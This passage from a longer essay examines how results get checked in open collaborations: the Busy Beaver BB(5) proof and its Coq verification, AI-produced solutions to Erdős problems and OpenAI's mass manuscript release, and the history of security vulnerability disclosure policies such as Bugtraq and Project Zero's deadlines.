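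Nobody could study 88 million machines one by one, so contributors wrote deciders. A decider is a program that takes a machine and, in finite time, returns "halts", "never halts" or "unknown". It may return "unknown" for any machine, but an answer of "halts" or "never halts" must be correct.

The simplest deciders look for loops. One five-state machine that Blanchard and colleagues describe eventually reaches two neighbouring cells that both hold 1, with its head on the right-hand cell, in state B. It then takes these four steps:

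1. In state B it reads 1, writes 0, moves left and goes to state E.
2. In state E it reads 1, writes 1, moves right and goes to state C.
3. In state C it reads 0, writes 1, moves left and goes to state D.
4. In state D it reads 1, writes 1, moves right and goes to state B.

Both cells hold 1 again, the head is back on the right-hand cell, and the state is B. Nothing else on the tape has changed, so the machine must repeat these four steps forever.

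Some loops also drift along the tape. A machine that always writes 0, moves right and stays in state A never halts, even though it never returns to the same cell. The loop decider in the final proof handles both fixed and drifting loops. It records the state and symbol at each step and looks for a sequence that occurs twice in a row. If the head is in the same place at the start of both occurrences, the machine is in a fixed loop. If the head is at a new furthest point on the same side of the tape both times, the machine is repeating itself as it moves onto blank tape. The test is short, but Blanchard and colleagues found it surprisingly hard to prove that it never gives a wrong answer.

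### Two rules and twelve machines

At first the group voted on each decider separately. This was tedious, and members weren't sure what they were voting for. A forum thread, *[Debate & Vote] Deciders' validation process*, proposed fixed conditions instead. Two of them concerned correctness:

- Someone other than the author had to reproduce the decider and get matching results.
- The decider needed a written proof of correctness, which another person had to check.

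A decider also had to settle at least 10 percent of the machines still open. Once a decider met the conditions, a maintainer would announce it on Discord and accept it if nobody objected within about two weeks.

A written proof can expose a flawed algorithm, and reproduction can expose a program that implements the algorithm incorrectly. The group needed both for a decider that worked backward. *[Decider] Backward reasoning* explains that the decider starts from every way a machine could halt and works out, step by step, what could have come before. If every backward path soon ends in a contradiction, the machine can't halt after a long run.

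This decider came with a proof of correctness, but its code had three bugs. Four members found the first, and after repairs the decider settled 2,243,340 machines. Fixing a second bug reduced that number to 2,035,610. The third came to light when a newcomer called TonyG, who was learning about the project by reproducing its results, wrote a separate version and got 2,035,598.

TonyG listed the 12 machines that made up the difference, with a counterexample for each. For instance, machine 4864409 halts after 500 steps when started in state A on the tape 001100001101. The decider searched back only 300 steps, so it should not have been able to rule out a halt.

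The fault was in code meant to save time by skipping configurations the search had already seen. It stored each configuration as text without recording where on the tape it began, so it could mistake one configuration for another. A contributor called Iijil pointed out that the code was unnecessary, because a correct backward search never reaches the same configuration twice.

The group withdrew all of the decider's results, as it announced in *[October 2nd 2022] Bug in backward reasoning, back to 3,574,222 machines* (2022). It restored them once the author's corrected program and TonyG's program settled the same 2,035,598 machines, which left 1,538,624 open. The group had accepted the decider before it adopted the reproduction rule, so the rule did not catch the bug, but TonyG had voluntarily done the check the rule would have required.

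The final proof implies that none of the 12 machines ever halts, and neither do any of the roughly 208,000 that the group dropped after the second bug. The faulty decider's answers were therefore right even though its method was invalid, and a reviewer who tested only the answers would have found nothing wrong. Shawn Ligocki, another contributor, suggested an even stricter comparison in which the programs would also have to agree on details such as how many steps back each search went.

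The 10 percent threshold was a form of triage, and it excluded some sound work. TonyG had found 566 more drifting loops. The search took about 12 hours, but checking the results took 0.4 seconds because the program had recorded where each loop began and ended. TonyG proposed that deciders should output such evidence whenever possible, so that reviewers would not have to trust the decider. The author of the backward decider liked the idea, but the group did not count the 566 machines because there were too few of them. It had left out 5,647 machines settled by another method for the same reason. These exclusions did little harm, since the machines stayed on the list and the results stayed on the forum for anyone to use later.

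### The proof by mxdys

Some contributors had already begun to use formal verification. Nathan Fenner verified a few deciders in 2022, and Maja Kądziołka began doing so in Coq (now called Rocq). According to BusyBeaverWiki's *Backward Reasoning*, she verified the backward decider in August 2023. But the group's consensus was that listing all the five-state machines inside a proof assistant would be impractical, because the formal work would be arduous and the computation too slow. At best, members expected to verify the deciders and keep trusting the database.

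In spring 2024 a pseudonymous contributor, mxdys, released Coq-BB5. Working entirely in Coq, it lists the machines, runs the deciders on them, and proves that both the listing and the deciders are correct. An early version left 82 machines undecided, and the next left only one, Skelet #17. The group announced the full proof on July 2, 2024, in bbchallenge's *BB(5) = 47,176,870* (2024).

| Method in the final proof | Machines settled |
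|---|---|
| Running briefly and checking for loops | 175,373,810 |
| Improved version of Skelet's method | 6,005,142 |
| Other closed sets | 6,617 |
| Running until the machine halts | 183 |
| Reduction to a machine already settled | 24 |
| Individual proofs | 13 |
| **Total** | **181,385,789** |

Skelet's method and the others in the third row rely on closed sets. If a set of configurations includes the blank starting tape, contains no halting configuration, and has no step leading out of it, the machine never halts. Finding such a set can take a long search, but checking one takes very little work. For 40 machines, Coq-BB5 contains sets that contributors had already found and only checks them, much as TonyG had proposed.

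Most of the 13 individual proofs came from Kądziołka's earlier work. One concerns Skelet #1, which behaves chaotically for about 5.4 × 10⁵¹ steps before it settles into a drifting loop of 8,468,569,863 steps. Ligocki and Pavel Kropitz worked this out with faster simulation methods, but Ligocki titled his 2023 blog post on it "Skelet #1 is infinite ... we think". Kądziołka then confirmed the result in Coq.

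The group had not expected such a proof, but Coq-BB5 built on two years of the group's work. Blanchard and colleagues count 27,274 lines of Coq, plus another 10,553 that include Kądziołka's imported proofs. Coq initially took about 13 hours to check the whole proof on a laptop, but later improvements cut this to about 45 minutes on 13 processor cores.

### What was left to review

With Coq-BB5, reviewers no longer had to trust the database, the deciders or mxdys. If any machine were missing from the list, or any decider could wrongly return "never halts", Coq would reject the proof. Reviewers still had to trust Coq itself and check that the formal statement correctly expressed the claim about BB(5), because a definition that allowed too few machines, for example, would have made it a different theorem.

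The proof keeps the theorem and the definitions it uses in a separate, commented file of 121 lines to make that check easy. The whole proof is about 300 times as long. Blanchard and colleagues say that people can read the file without knowing Coq. A reviewer can compare the file with Radó's problem and run Coq on the rest without knowing how Skelet #17 works.

Two Coq experts, Yannick Forster and Théo Zimmermann, reviewed the proof before the announcement. According to the project's page for mxdys's *Coq-BB5* (2024), they agreed that the formal statement corresponds to BB(5) = 47,176,870, that the proof compiles without particular problems, and that it relies on only one axiom. That axiom, which mathematicians widely accept, is that two functions are equal if they give the same output for every input. Blanchard and colleagues add that the experts ruled out the possibility that the proof exploits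 a bug in Coq.

The page links to the review, a Discord message, and describes the project's review system as "extremely minimal". Forster later helped make the proof run faster, and both experts became co-authors of the paper, so they are no longer outsiders. But because the statement is so short, other people can repeat the most important part of their review. Stérin presented the paper at STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, on June 24, 2026, almost two years after the announcement, according to BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026), the project's monthly newsletter.

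A Lean translation of the proof has since made it less necessary to trust Coq. Marcelo Fornet used Claude to translate most of the proof in July 2026, and translations of the proofs for the two hardest machines completed it on July 25, according to the July issue of BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026). The translation protects less against a mistake in the statement, because a translator could copy the mistake into Lean.

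The group still used reproduction for results that Coq had not fully proved. One such result was that a halting five-state machine can leave at most 4,098 ones on the tape. The group calculated that number from a list of machines exported from the Coq proof, so it asked for three independent calculations, and all three agreed.

Blanchard and colleagues believe that welcoming anonymous contributors helped people feel at ease. Their paper lists mxdys, savask and Iijil as authors under those names alone. Anonymous work can easily go unread elsewhere, but here reviewers didn't need to know who had written a proof, because Coq would have rejected a faulty step whether it came from Lindemann or mxdys.

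### Independent pieces and a crowded chat server

The work suited a group of strangers because each machine was a separate problem. Contributors could write a decider for one family of machines in any programming language, without understanding anyone else's decider, and they shared more than 20 code repositories. A bug in one decider did not affect the others' results, whereas a single false rule invalidated Lind's monograph on Fermat's theorem. Most open problems have no list of cases that contributors can settle separately.

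The group was also lucky that no five-state machine turned out to depend on a very hard mathematical problem, which Blanchard and colleagues find surprising. One such machine could have left the conjecture open, however well the group had checked the other 181 million.

Many newcomers said the project overwhelmed them. By 2025 its Discord server had about 1,300 members, and some 400 people had posted about 135,000 messages. A few volunteers had to keep track of what the group had learned. Even TonyG, who had just found a bug that regular members had missed, did not know where to post the idea for checkable evidence. The forum was hard to navigate, and TonyG expected anything posted on Discord to be "lost in the noise". The group had no gatekeepers to reject unusual ideas, but members could still overlook those ideas.

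### Six states

The group has since made rapid progress on six-state machines. BusyBeaverWiki lists 1,458,704 open machines in May 2023 and 608 on October 30, 2026. The later figure counts machines as one if settling one would settle the other. Without that grouping, 1,303 remain, according to BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*. *BB(6)* also reports that contributors have used AI much more for six-state machines than they did for five-state ones.

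Contributors now often submit a proof about a single machine, and mxdys confirms it in Rocq. On September 4, 2026, for example, the Discord user fifi_49513 claimed to have proved that one machine never halts, and mxdys had confirmed the proof by the next day (BusyBeaverWiki, *TMBR*, September 2026). The group treats AI-written formal proofs the same way. In October it listed as unofficial 22 such proofs about machines with two states and five symbols, and mxdys had confirmed them all by November 3. This vetting is quick and strict, but much of it depends on mxdys, a volunteer who has also posted nearly all the six-state lists since August 2024.

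Contributors may be unable to determine whether some of the remaining machines halt. In June 2024 they identified one such machine, now called Antihydra. Its behavior depends on the sequence that begins 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135, where each number is 1.5 times the previous one, rounded down. Antihydra halts only if, at some point, the sequence has produced more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones.

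Antihydra almost certainly never halts. It would halt only if the count of odd numbers overtook twice the count of even ones, and it is already very far behind. Under a probabilistic model that treats odd and even numbers as equally likely, the chance of this is less than one in 10^200,000,000. The group still counts Antihydra as open because such a model can be badly wrong. Blanchard and colleagues note that a poor one can give a 100 percent chance of halting to a machine that provably never halts. They predict that nobody will ever prove the value of BB(6), although Brady made the same prediction about BB(5) in 1990.

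## Erdős problems and proofs written with AI

The website Erdős Problems lists more than 1,200 questions, some loosely worded. Before checking a proof, a reviewer there may have to work out what the problem meant and whether somebody solved it decades ago. The whole statement of the Busy Beaver theorem, by contrast, fits in 121 lines, and everyone involved agrees on what it means.

Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, scattered thousands of problems through his papers and letters and offered cash prizes for some of them. In 2023 Thomas Bloom, a mathematician now at the University of Manchester, began collecting them on a website, mainly for his own use. By the second half of 2026 the site listed 565 solved problems and 652 open ones, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*.

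### How a problem moves from open to solved

Bloom decides the status of each problem on Erdős Problems. In the site's FAQ, he asks anyone with news about a problem to comment under it or email him. The FAQ mentions no panel or vote, and no fixed conditions like those the Busy Beaver group set for its deciders. Each open problem carries a warning that its status "reflects the current belief of the owner of this website", and that readers should search the literature before spending much effort on it. Huschenbeth (2026) notes in *Open Erdös Problems Milestone* that the site counts a problem as open if it is labelled "falsifiable", which means that a finite computation could refute it if it is false.

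The requirements for prize money are stricter. The Combinatorics Foundation, a separate body, pays only after a reputable journal has published the solution. The Göttingen Academy also required publication in 1908, but it did not specify a reputable journal and had to deal with proofs published in insurance papers.

Bloom added the comment sections in August 2025, and Alexeev's *Formalization of Erdős problems* describes them as active almost at once. One early exchange concerned Problem 1102, about sets of whole numbers with no repeated prime factors. In November Wouter van Doorn, who works for a customer service company and never finished his master's degree in mathematics, posted partial progress made without AI. Later that day Terence Tao, one of the best-known mathematicians alive, said that the argument had a flaw. The two discussed it until Tao agreed that van Doorn was right. If Tao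 had been refereeing for a journal, his first impression might have been enough to get the paper rejected, but in a comment thread van Doorn could answer him immediately.

As of February 2026, Bloom's questions and answers contained no rule about AI-written submissions, so an AI-written proof goes into the same comment threads as any other and is checked only if someone chooses to read it. Bloom has declined to add AI features to the site and does not use AI to collect or transcribe the problems.

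### Ten solutions that already existed

In October 2025 the mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney used ChatGPT to search the literature on an Erdős problem that the site listed as open, and it found a paper with the solution. According to Scientific American, he and Mark Sellke, a mathematician who had recently joined OpenAI, then used ChatGPT to find lost solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to another 11.

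Kevin Weil, a vice president at OpenAI, announced on social media that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. Bloom replied that this was "a dramatic misrepresentation". He explained that GPT-5 had found existing papers he had not known about, and that "open" on his site meant only that he knew of no solution. Weil had taken it to mean that mathematicians had tried for decades and failed. Bloom could correct him quickly because he only had to explain the label, not check any mathematics. Weil deleted the post, and the episode was over within about two days.

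Tao keeps a public log of AI contributions to the Erdős problems, and by February 2026 AI tools had helped get about 100 of them marked as solved, mostly through literature search. In the 20 months before the comment sections opened, only 111 problems had changed status by any method. The tracking page *Erdős problems in the AI era* shows the resolved share of the list rising from 35.5 to 47.2 percent.

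A log of contributions is a poor guide to how often the tools fail, because people who get nothing useful from a chatbot seldom report it. Systematic trials are better for that. In January 2026 Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), a team led by Google DeepMind, ran the company's Gemini model on 700 problems marked open. After an AI checker had screened the output, mathematicians graded the surviving candidates and could reach a clear verdict on 200:

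| Verdict | Candidates |
|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 |
| Correct, but for a reading of the problem that Erdős did not intend | 50 |
| Correct, but already in the literature | 9 |
| Correct and apparently new | 4 |

The AI checker had already passed all 200, so more than two-thirds of what it approved was wrong. If the reviewers had checked only the logic, they would have wrongly counted 59 of the other 63 as new solutions. In May a separate DeepMind team reported that its agent had solved 9 of 353 open problems, for a few hundred dollars each. All 353 had already been stated in a formal language.

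### Problem 728, from posting to confirmation

Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, both in their early 20s, met on a Discord server about AI in the summer of 2025. Barreto is an undergraduate at Cambridge, and Price studied some mathematics at college but left before finishing. In December they began giving batches of Erdős problems to GPT-5.2. They found that it made little progress if they told it a problem was unsolved, so they presented the problems as easier than they were.

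Early on Christmas morning, Barreto posted a proof for Problem 333 and wrote that it was, to the best of their knowledge, the first Erdős problem solved entirely by a language model. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the question himself in a 1977 paper. Barreto admitted the mistake, said it was the second time this had happened to him, and asked everyone on the site to put more effort into searching the literature.

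By January 4, 2026, the pair had a solution to Problem 728, which is about when one product of factorials divides another. This time nobody could find an earlier proof. Barreto used Aristotle, an AI tool from the startup Harmonic, to turn the argument into a proof that Lean could check. Nat Sothanaphan, a software engineer and the most prolific commenter on the site, had ChatGPT rewrite the formal proof in ordinary mathematical language and posted the result. Later that month Tao called Problem 728 a milestone and said AI had solved it "more or less autonomously". He added that people had found similar results proved by similar methods.

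That verdict depended on three separate checks. Lean checked the logic automatically, while the site's users had to search for earlier solutions and agree on what the problem was. None of these checks required anyone to trust Barreto, whose previous claim had failed ten days earlier.

Price has since had a more significant success with Problem 1196, which concerns sets of whole numbers in which no member divides another. In April 2026 he prompted a chatbot directly and got a solution in about 80 minutes. Physics World contrasts this approach with training special models on mathematical data. Price usually checks a solution by giving it to a fresh copy of the chatbot and repeating until no objections remain, but he says he does not know enough mathematics to verify the result. He needed readers who did, one of whom was Jared Lichtman of Stanford, who had already proved a well-known Erdős conjecture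 about the same kind of sets. In May, Price, Barreto, Lichtman, Tao and others co-authored a paper resolving the problem.

Price was lucky to find readers. Bloom told Quanta Magazine that people without the background to check their AI's output now post many papers of 100 to 200 pages in which AI has done the proving, checking and writing. He said nobody had read them and nobody ever would. Some may be correct, but a sound proof would look much like the rest, and the site has no way to tell which papers are right.

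### Proving the wrong statement

A proof assistant would seem to be the obvious remedy, but it checks a proof against whatever statement the user has typed in. For the Busy Beaver theorem, experts could settle that statement once. Each Erdős problem needs its own, and Problem 728 shows how one can go wrong. Its usual wording takes a small positive number *ε* and a positive number *C*, and asks for whole numbers *a*, *b* and *n* such that:

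- *a* and *b* are both larger than *εn*;
- *a*! × *b*! divides *n*! × (*a* + *b* − *n*)!;
- *a* + *b* is larger than *n* + *C* log *n*.

Here *n*! means the product of all the whole numbers from 1 to *n*. If *a* = *n*, then *a* + *b* − *n* = *b*, so the second condition only requires *n*! × *b*! to divide itself, which it always does. Any sufficiently large *b* satisfies the other two conditions. With *n* = 10, *b* = 7 and *C* = 1, for example, *a* + *b* is 17, which is greater than 10 + log 10, or about 12.3. Lean would accept this as a complete proof of the literal statement, but the proof would be worthless because Erdős clearly wanted cases where the divisibility is not automatic.

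The site's users therefore reconstructed what he had probably meant. Their version also requires *a* + *b* to be smaller than *n* + *C*′ log *n*, for any *C*′ larger than *C*. If *a* equals *n*, then *b* must be larger than *εn* but smaller than *C*′ log *n*. This is impossible for large *n*, because *n* grows much faster than its logarithm, and choosing *C*′ close enough to *C* rules out the small values of *n* as well. Barreto's proof settles this version. Anyone who knows some Lean can compare the ten or so lines of the Lean statement with the original problem, which is far easier than finding a bad step in a long proof. But Lean doesn't flag the loophole, so somebody has to notice it first.

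A proved statement can match one source for a problem but not another. In November 2025 Harmonic's Aristotle proved Problem 124, about writing whole numbers as sums of distinct powers of several given bases. An announcement on social media traced the problem to a paper from the 1990s and presented it as open for nearly 30 years. The version in that paper is harder, because the number 1 does not count as a power of each base, and the proof does not settle it. Aristotle proved an easier version that Erdős asked in later papers. Bloom called the solution nice but, in hindsight, very simple, and pointed out that a problem can stay open for three decades without anybody working on it.

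### OpenAI's release of October 6

AI companies could find people to read their results when they had only one important result to announce. On May 20, 2026, OpenAI published a counterexample to Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a famous claim from 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. In a companion paper, nine leading mathematicians discussed the proof's correctness and importance and gave their own simplified version. One of them, Timothy Gowers, wrote that he would have recommended the proof to a top journal without hesitation.

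On October 6 the company released 722 manuscripts on 372 problems from across mathematics in a public code repository. At ten hours a paper, reading them all once would take 7,220 hours, or about four years of full-time work, and the 199-page paper would need far more than ten hours. According to *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue on the computer scientist Lance Fortnow's website, the repository's description says that the papers are at different stages of verification and that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

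Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) went through the release four days later in *On mass-produced math*. OpenAI's model had tried about 4,000 problems. Of the 372 in the release, the company counted 63 percent as fully solved and another 27 percent as solved in special cases. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42 percent, or about 156 problems. For the other 216 or so, readers had to rely on the written argument. OpenAI said in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it would add more formal proofs as it obtained them.

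OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing them because of a wrong sign, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The sign error invalidated an argument in one paper, and the other two used a construction that depended on it. By October 10 the company had also repaired 14 proofs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level. These 17 corrections are a minimum, since they include only errors found within four days.

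Because the papers cite one another, a mistake can do more damage than a bug in one Busy Beaver decider did. For example, one 62-page paper claims to prove that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether it has a solution in fractions. The proof relies on two other new results from the same release, which nobody had confirmed when Leech and colleagues wrote, so checking all 62 pages would not have shown whether the theorem was true.

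With formal proofs, the main task left was to check that the formal statements matched the original problems, and Leech and colleagues found that nobody had yet confirmed this. Some statements were easy to compare. The 199-page paper proves a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis, and its Lean statement takes nine lines and uses Mathlib's vetted definition of the zeta function. An outside user also reran the check. Other statements did not match at all. By Buzzard's later count, the code for roughly one in eight papers did not state the main theorem. The label "formalised" was the main help readers had in deciding which papers in the collection to trust.

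### What now limits review

Formal proofs are becoming easier to write. In Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, Konstantin Kakaes reports that by November 2026 Anthropic had cut the time it needed to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem from 11 days to 30 hours. The startup Axiom Math formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a proof spread over tens of thousands of pages. In the process, it found 96 errors that human referees had missed in 47 published papers, all of them minor and correctable.

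Formalisation can also settle claims that have gone too long without a full review. In 2013 Harald Helfgott, a mathematician in France, announced a proof that every odd number above 5 is the sum of three primes. The first version had problems, which he believed he had fixed, but the revised proof ran to more than 500 pages. A formal check confirmed it on November 10, 2026. Helfgott was an established researcher, and an unknown author with a proof of that length would probably have waited longer.

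The quality of automatic formalisation still varies. In May 2026 Meta claimed in a paper to have formalised 26 mathematics textbooks, but experts found the output full of errors. Experts still have to read the definitions and the theorem, and there are few of them for any given topic. Cohn (2026) argues in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* that people cannot work out which answers they need without understanding the mathematics behind them. He is writing about the purpose of research, but the point also applies to checking, because only someone who understood Problem 728 would have seen that the problem as literally worded was too easy.

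Some of those people do not want the job. In its *AHM Statement on OpenAI's October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026), the Association for Human Mathematics objected that mathematicians had not asked for this work. OpenAI had asked the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (2026), which prominent mathematicians had launched two weeks before, how to release its results. But according to the association, the group's first statement began by saying that companies should not test advanced problems on internal models at all. Volunteers have also left the Erdős site. Tao has stepped away to get his own work done, and Noga Alon of Princeton, who has solved dozens of the problems, has stopped trying because he sees no point now that AI can solve them.

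Curl's maintainers faced a similar flood of AI-written security reports and could close the ones that failed. Mathematicians have so far mostly built sites for sharing the work of reading proofs. In September, *ProofForum* (Trombetti, 2026) introduced a site where mathematicians can openly examine, correct and eventually validate AI-generated results. In November, a committee led by Xinyi Yuan of Peking University opened MathHelm (2026), a forum for the October papers and others like them.

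MathHelm asks researchers to register under their real names, whereas the Busy Beaver group accepted work from people it knew only by a username. The difference makes sense because Rocq could check mxdys's proof, but a comment saying that page 40 looks right is only as reliable as the judgement of the person who wrote it. The committee says mathematicians have no obligation to check AI-generated papers, and it asks for remarks as small as an explanation of one step or a missing reference. Contributing therefore takes little effort, and specialists who each read a few pages may well find errors that nobody would have found alone. However, this does not ensure that anyone reads the remaining pages, and nobody may have opened a paper that has no comments.

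## How security researchers came to disclose flaws

In the 1990s, security researchers could not make software companies read their reports, just as MathHelm's organisers cannot make anyone read a paper. The researchers got round this by publishing the flaws they found, which made it embarrassing for companies to ignore a report. Today's rules for reporting flaws are a compromise that grew out of the resulting dispute.

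### Bugtraq and full disclosure

In the early years of computer networks, someone who found a vulnerability usually told only the vendor (the company or project responsible for the software). From 1988 researchers could also report to CERT, a clearing house that verified flaws, alerted vendors and published the details once a fix was ready. *Bug secrecy vs. full disclosure* (Schneier, 2001) explains that vendors had no reason to hurry because CERT waited for the fix, and many flaws stayed open for years. Some vendors threatened researchers who wanted to go public.

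Scott Chasin started the Bugtraq mailing list in November 1993, partly out of frustration with CERT. Its members published flaws whether or not the vendor had responded, a practice known as full disclosure. By February 2000 the list had more than 40,000 subscribers. In *Wearing Many Hats*, Goerzen and Coleman credit full disclosure with helping the hackers of the 1990s win acceptance as security professionals.

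At first, some researchers announced that a flaw existed but withheld the details. Schneier recalls in *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'* that vendors called such flaws "theoretical" and did nothing. By his account, vendors began to fix flaws only when researchers published the full details.

Attackers also read Bugtraq. In 2001 Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response center, called publishing the details of flaws "information anarchy" and pointed to Code Red, Nimda and other malicious programs that had appeared after researchers showed how particular flaws worked. Duo's *History of Vulnerability Disclosure* describes how David Litchfield demonstrated an attack on Microsoft's database software at a conference and later realised that someone might have used the code as a template for the Slammer worm, which infected 75,000 users in minutes. Litchfield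 came to doubt that publishing sample code was always worth it.

The two sides disagreed mainly about what attackers already knew. If attackers had already found a flaw, keeping it secret left users exposed without their knowing it, but if they hadn't, publishing it gave them a new way to attack. Nobody could tell which was true of a given flaw, so neither side could win the argument in general.

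### From five days to ninety

The pseudonymous rain forest puppy (2000) wrote the best-known early compromise, *RFPolicy for vulnerability disclosure*, in response to vendors' complaints that researchers never gave them a chance or had broken an unwritten rule about notice. The policy told Bugtraq readers exactly how much notice to expect. That October, rain forest puppy (2000) published a second version, *Full Disclosure Policy (RFPolicy) v2.0*, which incorporated more than 400 suggestions.

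The vendor had to answer a report within five working days, though it did not have to fix the flaw by then, and after that it had to send updates at least every five working days. If the vendor went silent, the researcher could publish the flaw. In return, researchers were to help the vendor reproduce the problem, partly for their own protection, since a researcher who refused might publish a flaw that did not exist.

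Vendors came to prefer what is now usually called coordinated disclosure, in which the researcher reports a flaw privately and holds back the details while the vendor prepares a fix. Schneier thought this was a good idea, but only as long as vendors believed the researcher would otherwise publish.

RFPolicy set no date for the fix. Project Zero, a Google team that has looked for unknown flaws in widely used software since 2014, gave vendors 90 days. Its researchers had previously spent more than a decade letting vendors choose the date. Many fixes took over six months and some never came, according to Project Zero (2019), a policy page the team has since updated. The table combines figures from that page, Google (2015), and the team's public lists, *reporting transparency 2025* and *reporting transparency* for 2026.

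| Period | Reports counted | Fixed within 90 days | The rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to February 2015 | 154 (fixed only) | 85% | fixed later |
| February 2015 to July 2025 | 1,927 | 1,629 (85%) | 238 fixed in a 14-day grace period, 60 published unfixed |
| June to December 2025 | 38 | 24 (63%) | 13 fixed later, 1 overdue in March 2026 |
| January to early November 2026 | 63 | 54 (86%) | 3 fixed later, 6 overdue |

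Project Zero gives a higher figure for the long middle period, 96.9 percent, because it counts fixes made in the grace period as on time. The last row leaves out 44 reports of unfixed flaws that were still within their deadline. Five of the six overdue reports in that row concern Android or Pixel phones, which are Google's own products.

Until November 13, 2026, Project Zero gave vendors that met the deadline another 30 days to get the fix to users before it published the details. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, announced that the team would instead publish every flaw 90 days after reporting it, whether or not a fix existed. The limit will fall to 60 days on February 2, 2027, and to 30 days on January 3, 2028. The few exceptions include flaws that attackers are already using, which follow a separate Google policy.

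Silvanovich gives AI as the reason. Attackers can now find the same flaws sooner and work out an attack from a published fix almost immediately, so the extra 30 days protected nobody. The team also finds several flaws a week in software where it once found a few a year, so it no longer has time to negotiate with vendors over whether each one is fixed.

Vendors objected that a sudden change would expose users to unfixed flaws. They also feared having to fix flaws Project Zero reported before more serious ones that had no deadline. The 2026 list suggests their worry about speed is justified. Of the 57 flaws vendors had fixed, 36 took 60 days or less and only 19 took 30 days or less.

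The change also weakens Project Zero's older argument that publishing an unfixed flaw did little harm because turning the team's reports into working attacks took a lot of expert work. If AI now does much of that work, publishing an unfixed flaw is more dangerous than before, although keeping it secret is also less useful.

### What happens to a report

Projects differ in the details, but a report that ends in a fix usually goes through these steps:

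1. The researcher looks up the vendor's security contact and sends the report privately.
2. The vendor's staff run the researcher's reproducer and decide whether the behaviour is a vulnerability.
3. They rate its severity, often with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. It produces a score from 0 to 10 based on questions such as whether the attacker needs an account and whether the attack works over a network.
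4. Developers write a fix, and someone runs the reproducer again to see whether it still works.
5. An authorised organisation assigns a CVE number, a public identifier made up of a year and a serial number. Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in widely used encryption software, is CVE-2014-0160.
6. The vendor releases the fix with an advisory, a notice that lists the affected versions and the CVE number and usually credits the researcher.

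Project Zero ignores a flaw's severity when setting deadlines, although severity helps a vendor decide what to fix first. Silvanovich argues that severity affects how much harm a flaw can do, not how likely attackers are to find it.

The MITRE Corporation, a US nonprofit, launched the CVE system in 1999 so that everyone would use the same name for the same flaw. More than 400 organisations can now issue CVE numbers. Most are software companies and open-source projects that cover their own products, but they also include national response teams and security firms. If no other organisation covers a product, the researcher can ask MITRE for a number.

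This arrangement lets many vendors judge reports about their own products. If a vendor rejects a report, the reporter can appeal to the vendor's root, the organisation that supervises it in the CVE system, and then to a top-level root, such as MITRE or the US cybersecurity agency CISA. Vendors can use the same route to contest a CVE number that someone else issued for their product, as curl's maintainers have done. The public record can carry a "disputed" label while the parties disagree about whether a flaw is real. A CVE number therefore shows that somebody authorised to issue it accepted the claim, but that person may never have run a reproducer.

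When a vendor refuses to fix a flaw, Project Zero publishes its report, marked "WontFix", with its own assessment of the vendor's reply. The team says vendors have judged its reports much more carefully as a result. Of the 376 flaws it reported under its standard deadline from 2019 to 2021, vendors marked 14 "WontFix", according to Schoen (2022).

Publishing rejected reports also lets outsiders look for valid ones that were wrongly rejected, which usually go unnoticed. This has little downside for Project Zero because its reports are nearly always sound. A project such as curl, which rejects most reports from strangers, would mostly be publishing invalid ones.

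### What a working demonstration can settle

A reviewer who can run code that reproduces a flaw doesn't need to know who wrote the code. In August 2013 Khalil Shreateh, an unemployed Palestinian programmer, told Facebook that he could post on any user's page, even a stranger's. He had posted on the page of Sarah Goodin, a college friend of the company's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, and he sent Facebook a link to the post. The employee who opened the link saw only an error message, because Goodin shared her page only with friends. When Shreateh reported the flaw again, Facebook replied that it was not a bug.

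Shreateh then posted on Zuckerberg's own page. A Facebook engineer contacted him within minutes, and the company fixed the flaw. Facebook refused him its usual reward because he had tested the flaw on real users without their permission. Its security chief admitted, however, that the company had been too dismissive.

Shreateh's first demonstration had worked, but the reviewer could not see the result. Two test accounts that Facebook's staff could log into would probably have convinced them without involving Goodin or Zuckerberg.

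A demonstration is much weaker evidence when others cannot repeat it. In 2006 two researchers showed a conference a video of themselves taking over an Apple laptop in less than a minute, but viewers could not rerun the attack or vary the conditions. Schneier's *Faux Disclosure* (2006) quotes an essay that describes this as disclosing a flaw without really disclosing it.

Withholding the details can leave a dispute open for years. In 2001 the cryptographer Niels Ferguson said he had broken HDCP, Intel's system for encrypting video sent to a screen. He did not publish the method because he feared prosecution under US copyright law. Intel called the break theoretical and maintained that HDCP was secure. Schneier pointed out that customers had no information to judge by and could only choose whom to trust.

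In September 2010, an anonymous person posted what appeared to be HDCP's master key, from which anyone could calculate working keys for individual devices. Intel tested it and confirmed that it worked. It is unknown whether the poster used an attack like Ferguson's, but Intel could confirm that the system was broken without knowing the method or the poster's name.

Companies have sometimes taken legal action against researchers whose findings were correct. In 2005 Cisco had Mike Lynn's slides cut out of a conference's printed materials and took legal action after he demonstrated an attack on its routers. Courts have sometimes sided with researchers. When the chipmaker NXP tried to stop an article about a flawed chip, a Dutch court found that the damage came from making and selling the chip, as Schneier (2008) reports in *Boston Court's Meddling With "Full Disclosure" Is Unwelcome*.

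### Trusting a cipher

No program can demonstrate that a system has no flaws. Cryptographers therefore publish the design of a new cipher, invite everyone to attack it, and begin to trust it only after years of failed attacks. Some alignment contests have borrowed this test. Cryptographers also attack weakened versions of a cipher to see how far the full version is from failing. AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, scrambles data in at least ten rounds, so an attack that works on seven rounds helps them judge the remaining margin but does users no harm.

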